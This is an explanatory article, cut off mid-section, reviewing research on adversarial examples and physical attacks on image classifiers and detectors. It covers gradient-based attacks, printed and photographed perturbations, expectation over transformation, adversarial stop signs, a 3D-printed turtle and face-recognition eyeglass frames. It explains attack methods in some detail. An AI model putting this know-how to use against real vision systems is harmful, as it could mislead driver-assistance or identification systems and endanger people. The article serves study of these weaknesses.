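# Physical adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the limits of PGD adversarial training

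## How small changes to an image fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied adversarial examples most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "stop sign" or "panda". An attacker can edit the image file, which is a digital attack, or alter a real object or a print whose image reaches the model only through a camera, which is a physical attack. One of the main defences, PGD adversarial training, trains a model on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights. Attack and defence both rely on calculating how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error.

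### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, or that value rescaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one label from a fixed set. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe how a neural network does this. The values pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number.

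Training requires a measure of how wrong a network's answer is, called the loss. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. If a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "stop sign" for a picture of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1, and if it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

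An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and vary the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss, a negative entry means that lowering it would, and the size of the entry is the strength of the effect. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes all 3,072 entries in a single pass. Anyone who has the model can therefore work out which way to change each pixel value in a given image to raise the loss the most, using about as much computation as one training step on one image.

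### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. For example, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled each one an ostrich.

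Their comparison with random noise is more informative than the ostrich examples. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they added noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The networks tolerated large changes to the image in most directions, but very small changes in a few particular directions made them fail.

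Computer security researchers independently found much the same thing. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. They changed each malicious file by following the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. After five to ten small additions to each file, a linear classifier missed nearly all of them. Neural networks seemed to hold up better, but this was because their score was almost flat over large regions, which left the search with almost no gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the search worked on the networks too. A model can therefore look robust simply because its gradients are useless to one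 particular attack, a problem that recurs throughout later work on defences.

Others had fooled classifiers on purpose before either group did. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. The new finding in 2013 was that deep networks, then the best image models available, had the same weakness.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

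Researchers mostly measure how small a perturbation is with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the largest norm the attacker is allowed. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, every pixel value may change, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.

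The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.03 and an l2 norm of about 1.7. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on makes both norms equal 1. A sticker on a sign is closer to the second case because it changes a few pixels by a lot, so it exceeds any small l-infinity budget, however little of the sign it covers. Carlini and Wagner remark that no such norm perfectly measures what people perceive, and researchers use them largely because they are easy to compute and compare.

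Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output a specific wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute its gradients. NIST notes that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a different model, whose internals are available, and then uses it on the target.

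A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of test images or runs in which the attack has its intended effect. As Carlini and Wagner point out, robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where the first one failed; establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

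### One step along the gradient

The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers it.

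Spending the whole budget on every pixel looks crude, but for a linear model it is the best possible attack. Take a model that computes one score,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

and answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero. Changing the first pixel value by some amount moves the score by that amount times the first weight, and likewise for the rest. With no change larger than ε, the most that pixel i can take off the score is ε times the absolute value of its weight. The attacker gets this by lowering the pixel if its weight is positive and raising it if the weight is negative. The pixels do not interfere with one another, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once, and the score falls by

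$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

In this model the loss rises whenever the score falls, so the sign of the gradient picks out precisely this perturbation.

With 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. Changing every input by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score therefore reduces it by about 0.96, although no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range. Any image that the model called a stop sign with a score below 0.96 now gets the wrong label. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less. The gap widens with image size because, at a given average weight, the coordinated shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

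Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, where it holds exactly because the model is linear up to a final step that converts its score to a probability. They trained the model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the gradient sign step. The budget was large, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

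### Does the linear argument explain deep networks?

The same step also fools deep networks, which are not linear. With the same budget, Goodfellow and colleagues got a deep network to misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the example. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

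Later measurements fit this account only in part. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the fast method on 50,000 photographs, using the Inception v3 network. The smallest budget they tried, 2 steps out of 255, already halved the share of images for which the network's first answer was right. But raising the budget as far as 32 steps made little further difference, whereas a linear model's accuracy would have kept falling. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the account more directly. It treats a network as a patchwork of linear pieces and counts the pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. That line crosses many pieces, and crosses them more densely than lines in random directions do. The network is therefore not linear over the distance that the attack covers, contrary to the assumption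 in the original explanation.

The linear model still seems the right way to understand why thousands of tiny changes can add up, though NIST offers a different possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. The linear model is only a rough description of a deep network. It holds near the starting image and gets less accurate further out, so in practice attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The common form of this method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Yan and Yin (2025) describe in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* as the de facto choice among gradient-based attacks.

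A second disagreement is more relevant to images taken by a camera. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny, rare pockets among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image by increasing amounts in the gradient sign direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. They argued that the direction of the change matters much more than the exact point.

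Transfer between models is evidence for the second view. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the examples built for the first, compared with about 2% of clean digits. When they enlarged the perturbations to about one and a half times their original size, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. Biggio and colleagues had found that a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files was nearly as useful to an attacker as the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others.

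### Test images, and the difference between a classifier and a detector

Most results on attacks and defences are based on four collections of images. ImageNet is a huge set of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest used 1,000 categories and, in 2012, about 1.4 million images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). CIFAR-10 is much smaller. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). LISA contains images of American road signs taken from video recorded on the road, and GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains images of German signs.

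In most road-sign experiments, the classifier receives a crop that already contains the sign and only has to name it. A detector receives the whole scene and has to find each object, draw a box around it and label it. Russakovsky and colleagues score detectors on both the objects they miss and the ones they report by mistake. NIST considers detectors harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat the labelling in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. A car needs a detector to find a sign before a classifier can name it, so fooling a sign classifier is weaker evidence about cars than it may seem.

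In every image attack described so far, the attacker writes numbers directly into the model's input. Somebody who wants a car to misread a stop sign can change only the sign, and the printer, lens, distance and light then determine which numbers reach the model. The linear example depends on thousands of coordinated changes of about 3% each, which a camera could easily blur away. But if adversarial examples fill broad regions, the perturbation need not arrive intact to work. Kurakin and colleagues asked in 2016 whether an attacker who has no control over individual pixels can still fool a model that gets its input through a camera.

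## What printing and photographing do to a perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. They did not adapt the perturbations to the printer or the camera, but many still fooled the network. Perturbations from the crudest of the three attacks survived best.

### The 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues ran three white-box attacks on the Inception v3 network, using ImageNet images. The first was the one-step fast gradient sign method. The second, the basic iterative method, changes each pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, recomputes the gradient and repeats. After each step, it resets any value outside the perturbation budget to the nearest allowed value. The third, the least-likely-class method, takes the same small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest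 probability for the original image. They added it because ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that turns one breed of sled dog into another is not very interesting. The least likely class is usually something quite different, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog.

They printed the clean and perturbed versions on ordinary paper with an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand under normal indoor lighting. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photo and cut out the individual images. When the program could not find a code, they discarded the photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. They deliberately left distance, angle and light uncontrolled, since small variations in these might ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. They did not seek out extreme angles or lighting.

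They tested each attack at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, with 102 images per condition, and ran every combination in two versions. In the average case, they picked images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed, with at least 80% confidence in its top answer. An attacker who has the model can run this check before printing anything, so the prefiltered case should favour the attacker.

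### Measuring what survives

The share of photos that the network gets wrong is a poor measure of survival. The network also misreads some photos of clean images, and some perturbed images never fooled it in the first place. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation:

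$$d = \frac{\text{number of images: clean right, adversarial wrong, transformed adversarial right}}{\text{number of images: clean right, adversarial wrong}}$$

Here the transformation is the whole sequence of printing, photographing and cropping. In the prefiltered case, every image is chosen to meet the two conditions in the denominator, so the denominator is the number of images. The numerator is the number of photos of adversarial images that the network classifies correctly, so the destruction rate equals the network's accuracy on those photos.

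The results at a budget of 16, counting only the network's first answer (top-1), were as follows.

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destroyed, average case | Destroyed, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
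| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

*The three accuracy columns are for the average case.*

The ranking of the attacks reverses when their images are printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method fooled the network on almost every image file, but in the photographs, accuracy recovered most of the way to the level for clean photos. Accuracy under the one-step attack barely changed. Some of its examples stopped working, but the photographs also caused new errors on images the network had classified correctly from the file.

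Smaller perturbations survived printing and photographing less often. For the one-step attack, the average-case destruction rate rose from 12.5% at a budget of 16 to 33.3% at 8, 46.7% at 4 and 61.1% at 2. At a budget of 4, the least-likely-class perturbations had practically no effect after being printed and photographed. The network classified 75.8% of the adversarial photos correctly, compared with 76.8% of the clean ones.

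Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker using the one-step method at a budget of 16 could expect about two thirds of the photographed images to get the wrong top label. That count is correct, but the network also misclassified about 20% of the clean photos in that condition, so the perturbation added about 43 percentage points to the error rate. The average-case destruction rates are also imprecise, because they leave out every image that the network misclassified when clean or classified correctly when perturbed. Judging by the accuracies, each rate in the table is based on roughly 50 to 80 images. The gaps between the three attacks are large enough to be meaningful with samples this small, but differences of a few points are not.

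### Why finely tuned perturbations are fragile

Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, made of many small changes that depend closely on one another, and that printing and photographing disrupt these dependencies. The one-step attack does not fine-tune its perturbation in this way.

The prefiltered case best supports this reading. Selecting the examples that fool the network most confidently raised the destruction rate for both iterative attacks, in the basic iterative case from 40.4% to 60.0%. It lowered the rate for the one-step attack, as expected. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected the increase, and suggest that iterative methods reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera destroys. They did not measure these adjustments directly, so this explanation remains a plausible inference from the results.

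They also tested simpler transformations one at a time on 1,000 images, without printing. At a budget of 16, changing brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the iterative examples, but no transformation destroyed all of them.

Suppose a perturbation raises one pixel by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16. Brightening the whole image adds the same amount to both, so the perturbation still changes the difference between them by 32. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, and the average of +16 and −16 is zero. If the perturbation had raised both pixels by 16, the average would still be +16. Blur therefore removes patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel and preserves those that stay the same over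 a wider area. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely.

Compression is still not a dependable defence. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examines such detectors under attacks with budgets of 2 to 8. Light JPEG compression weakened the perturbations and slightly improved the detectors' performance, but heavier compression hurt performance more than it helped. The detectors generally still misclassified the perturbed images.

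### What the experiment left open

The 2016 result covers flat paper, photographed from nearly straight ahead in ordinary indoor light, with one network, one printer and one phone. The perturbation also extended across the network's entire input image, not just one object in it.

Kurakin and colleagues' experiments were also limited mostly to white-box attacks. They did show several printouts to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app's labels changed from right to wrong. This demonstrates that a transfer attack can work through a camera, but they reported no success rate.

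Kurakin and colleagues regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve, because their attacks took no account of the printer or camera. An attacker can specialise by optimising a perturbation over many simulated viewing conditions, which later became the standard approach, or by having the attack learn from real photographs.

### Putting the printer and camera inside the attack

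Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took the second route. They wrote the whole system as

$$y = f(d(x + \delta))$$

where x is the original image, δ the perturbation, d everything that happens between the image file and the cropped photo, f the classifier and y its output. An attack needs to know how the loss changes with δ. Backpropagation can supply this for f, but nobody has an exact formula for d that it could differentiate.

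Xu and colleagues got around the problem with a straight-through estimator. The attack measures the loss on a real photograph of the printout, so the loss includes the true distortion, but it computes the gradient as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. They justify this by pointing out that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the corresponding pixel in the photo. The estimated gradient may therefore have the wrong size, but it should have the right sign, which is all that PGD uses under an l-infinity budget. They call the sign "always accurate", which seems too strong, because blur spreads one pixel's change over its neighbours, and the changes to those neighbours may push the loss the other way. They acknowledge that imperfect cropping also breaks the assumption.

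The test was very small, with six ImageNet images and 113 printouts. It used a ResNet-50 classifier, a colour laser printer and a hand-held phone. The classifier labelled five of the six clean images correctly, both on screen and on paper. Ordinary PGD reduced this to zero on screen at every budget from 2 to 16. Once the perturbed images were printed and photographed, the classifier labelled three correctly at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and two at 16. When PGD used feedback from the photographs, the classifier labelled two printed images correctly at a budget of 2, and none at 4, 8 or 16.

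These last perturbations worked less well on screen, where the classifier still got three of the six right at budgets of 4 and above, because the attack had adapted them to the printer and camera. A perturbation with a budget of 4 can evidently survive printing. The least-likely-class perturbations from 2016 lost nearly all their effect on paper at that budget because they were tuned to the original file, which the classifier never receives once the image is printed and photographed.

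The test used six images, one of which the classifier misread from the start, so the results show that such an attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work. Xu and colleagues also took only one photo of each printout, so they did not test whether the same printout would still fool the classifier when photographed from somewhere else.

### Where the loss arises

Xu and colleagues call printing the major obstacle, but they never measured it separately from photography. More recent work helps to separate the two.

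Colour is one source of loss. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The colours lost about 46% of their chroma, or vividness, and the median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which 1 is barely visible. It is less clear how much this matters to an attack. Their small physical test detected no effect from printed patches, but it could not rule out a success rate as high as 13.3%. Since the simulated rate was 12.1%, the test does not establish a gap between simulation and reality.

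Scanning offers a cleaner comparison because it removes the effects of distance, angle and room lighting. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers to tell blank from filled bubbles on ballot papers. They used common research models, not ones from real voting machines. Before printing, an attack with a budget of 16/255 reduced all six models' accuracy on blank bubbles to zero. After printing and scanning, accuracy returned to 100% for two models and was 96.2%, 84.4%, 13.6% and 0% for the others. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which alone destroys many small changes in brightness. But part of the recovery may come from a network trained to remove printing noise, which Mahmood and colleagues applied to every scan but did not account for when they computed the attack.

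Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, using four models and 144,000 printed examples, again with a denoising network. Under an l-infinity budget of 16/255, two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, went from 0% robust accuracy on screen to 100% on paper. The other two models barely recovered: a linear classifier went from 50% to 58.3%, and CaiT, a large transformer network, from 50% to 54.0%. The 2025 study had found the same split. The linear classifier's result makes sense because whatever part of the perturbation survives keeps its effect on the score. But CaiT is far from linear, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

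Kamal and colleagues also tried other kinds of budget and found that the strongest attacks on screen were not the strongest on paper. How closely a printed perturbation resembled its digital original did not predict its success either. That comparison is limited, though, because one of the best-reproduced perturbations changed only a single pixel and had hardly fooled the models on screen.

Cameras also add variation. For *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions, using a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive photos. This count exaggerates the disturbance because it includes pixels that changed by a single brightness step. But the largest change in any one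 pixel averaged about 75 steps, several times the perturbation budgets in the experiments above.

Biton and colleagues also measured how much of their effect patches lose when they are printed and photographed. Patches are perturbations confined to a small region where pixels may change by any amount. The tests used two object detectors and five objects, including a car and a stop sign. The detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted in digitally and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer. The printed patch thus lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital one, although the camera was only half a metre from the objects.

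## Perturbations designed to work from many viewpoints

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printouts from nearly straight ahead, but a car's camera films a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement makes printed adversarial signs mostly harmless. They expected a perturbation to work only over a small range of distances. A car would then misread a perturbed stop sign in only a few video frames, and a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

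### The test on printed stop signs

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photos to the sign and perturbed the crops to make YOLO, a widely used object detector, miss the sign. They used the one-step attack, the basic iterative attack and L-BFGS, the optimiser used in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 work. They gave the one-step attack a budget of 51 brightness steps, about three times the largest in the 2016 experiment, to show that even strong perturbations fail. They printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran YOLO on the photos.

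| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| One-step | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack cut detection of the signs by more than half at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the perturbed signs about as often as the clean ones. But it detected only 28% of the clean signs at that distance, which left little room for the attack to reduce detection.

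Distance did not weaken every perturbation. Lu and colleagues also perturbed 30 signs to fool a separate sign classifier, then tested the printouts on YOLO. At half a metre, YOLO detected 47% of the signs perturbed with a one-step attack, compared with 67% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected only 7%, compared with 30%. These perturbations were coarser, which probably made them easier to see from further away. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation has some distance at which it works best.

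They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it while YOLO processed two frames per second. YOLO rarely misidentified the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They gave no overall counts for the drives.

None of these attacks accounted for distance, so the tests could only show that perturbations designed for one view tend to fail in others. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector was also inefficient, because it was designed to suppress YOLO's entire output instead of just its score for stop signs. They left open whether anyone could construct a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

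### Averaging over viewing conditions

OpenAI published a reply about a week later. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 labelled one perturbed photo of a tabby cat a desktop computer, but enlarging the photo by 0.2% restored the correct label. Athalye then presented cat images that kept fooling the network at many scales and rotations. They were made with expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and Sutskever (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

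An ordinary targeted attack raises the target label's probability for only one version of the image, the file itself. EOT maximises an average over many versions, each distorted as a camera might distort it. In the expanded 2018 version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, the objective is

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

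Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and ŷ is the target label. The attack draws each t from a distribution T of viewing conditions, where one t might combine a rotation, a zoom, a change in brightness and some noise. The classifier receives t(x′), the altered image under those conditions, and E is the average over T.

The first term is higher when the target label is more probable. Its logarithm heavily penalises views in which the attack fails badly. A probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, while a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9. An attack therefore cannot score well if it succeeds perfectly in most views but fails completely in a few. The second term penalises visible change. It compares the altered and original images under the same conditions, using LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. The constant λ sets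 the penalty's weight. The 2017 version used a fixed l-infinity bound instead of this penalty.

The attack cannot average over every possible condition, so at each step it draws a few at random and averages their gradients. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and t includes rendering a computer model of the object from a random camera position. EOT relies on simulated conditions because backpropagation has to pass through t. Xu and colleagues' later attack learned from real photographs instead.

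Athalye and Sutskever showed why the random draws matter. They tried to make Inception v3 classify a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. Ordinary PGD worked only at the original size. An image optimised for five fixed levels fooled the network at those levels but not between them. EOT, which drew new levels at every step, worked across the whole range.

### Why a wider range needs a larger perturbation

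In the linear model with equal-sized weights, changing every input by 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96. Suppose the same perturbation must work in two views, and the direction in which a pixel should change in one view is unrelated to the direction in the other. The directions agree for about half the pixels, so changing those lowers the score in both views. Changing any of the other pixels lowers the score in one view but raises it equally in the other, which leaves the average unchanged. The score therefore falls by only 0.48 in each view, and the attacker needs a budget of 16/255 to lower it by 0.96. With four unrelated views, lowering the average score by 0.96 takes a budget of about 21/255.

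Real views of an object have a lot in common, so the required perturbation size should grow more slowly than this. It still grows, because each new condition rules out some of the changes that worked before. Athalye and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, no perturbation can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

Perturbations that work from more viewpoints tend to be easier to see. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, noted that OpenAI's cat image built to work at several scales had only slight blurring in the fur, while the one that also tolerated rotation had obvious artefacts. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a study of attacks with projected light, observe that robust physical examples often depend on conspicuous patterns and that subtle ones rarely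 work when captured by a real camera.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation, on 1,000 two-dimensional examples under random conditions. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. Solid objects are probably harder to perturb successfully because the camera sees a different part of the surface from each side.

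They then had two objects made on a colour 3D printer, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. The printer reproduced colours poorly, so they included random colour errors in T, along with changes in lighting and camera noise. They walked around each object and took 100 photos of it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. For the baseball, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

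labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the researchers' own announcement, described the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. The published counts do not support this, especially for the baseball. And with only two objects fabricated, nobody can tell from these results how often a third would work. All 100 photos of the turtle show the same print, so they measure how well that one object holds up as the viewpoint changes. On that question the result is strong, since an unperturbed turtle consistently got the right label.

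Researchers still commonly use EOT for three-dimensional adversarial objects. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) extends this work to camera-based policies that control robot arms.

### The dispute moves to detectors

The cat, the turtle and the baseball fooled classifiers, but the original objection was about detectors. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues returned to this difference by running two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on another group's photos and videos of stop signs. The signs had been altered with posters and stickers, and a sign classifier had misclassified them. Both detectors found them about as well as ordinary stop signs.

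Lu and colleagues suggested that the classifier's input made it unusually easy to fool. It received tight crops of the sign, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern falls in a slightly different place in each one. This seems a good reason to expect detectors to be harder to fool. But the other group had designed its signs to fool classifiers, so the test measured whether the attack transferred to detectors, not how well a detector would resist an attack designed for it.

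In December the same group built such an attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by minimising Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from videos in which a camera approaches a sign. A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single image, but hiding it across many views took large, obvious changes. They made three such patterns, all of which worked when inserted digitally into videos, but two of them fooled the detector only occasionally as printed signs.

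The third and most extreme pattern worked better. Faster R-CNN detected it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary stop sign nearby. The comparison may understate the effect because the ordinary sign was smaller and therefore harder to detect. The background made a large difference. In front of trees, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 close-up frames, so an approaching car's detector would still have found the sign before the car reached it, much as the group had argued in July.

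*ShapeShifter* (2018), another physical attack on Faster R-CNN, also used overt perturbations. A person would probably notice them but still recognize the stop sign. Physical attacks on detectors were therefore possible by 2018, but they required more visible perturbations than the small-perturbation research of 2013 and 2014 had suggested.

Lu and colleagues also tried changing only a small region of the sign. Even extremely strong changes hid the sign only sometimes, and mostly when it was far away. Changes to small regions had worked much better against classifiers.

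### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They first perturbed whole faces in image files, which succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, so they instead changed only the colours of the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image and could be altered by any amount.

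"Accessorize to a Crime" (Sharif et al., 2016) optimised a pattern for eyeglass frames over a set of real photos of the wearer, so that it would work in more than one photo. The objective also favoured smooth patterns, which survive blur better, and colours that a printer can reproduce.

Three of the researchers wore the frames. The team attacked two face-recognition networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, with the three wearers included in both. They tried untargeted attacks, which they called dodging, and targeted attacks, which they called impersonation, with the target person picked at random. They also recalculated the impersonation rates with a confidence threshold, since the operator of a real system may reject uncertain matches.

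| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 people | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 people | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to fool the smaller network. With the standard frames, C did not dodge recognition in any photo. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C, because C was the only one of the three wearers with glasses in its training photos.

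The impersonation results are better evidence than the dodging results. The baseline photos showed the wearers without the frames, so the dodging rates include any confusion that an ordinary pair of bright frames would have caused. That effect may not be small, since randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several images in a separate digital test on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. In the impersonation tests, two of the wearers were each identified as one chosen stranger in every photo, which random colours are very unlikely to cause.

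The photos also cover a narrow range of conditions. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for access control inside a building, but not for street surveillance. The experiment shows that a strong perturbation in a small area can survive printing, but it provides little evidence about the effects of distance and angle.

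### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied EOT to a small area of the image and dropped the requirement that the change be subtle. They also wanted one patch to work in any scene:

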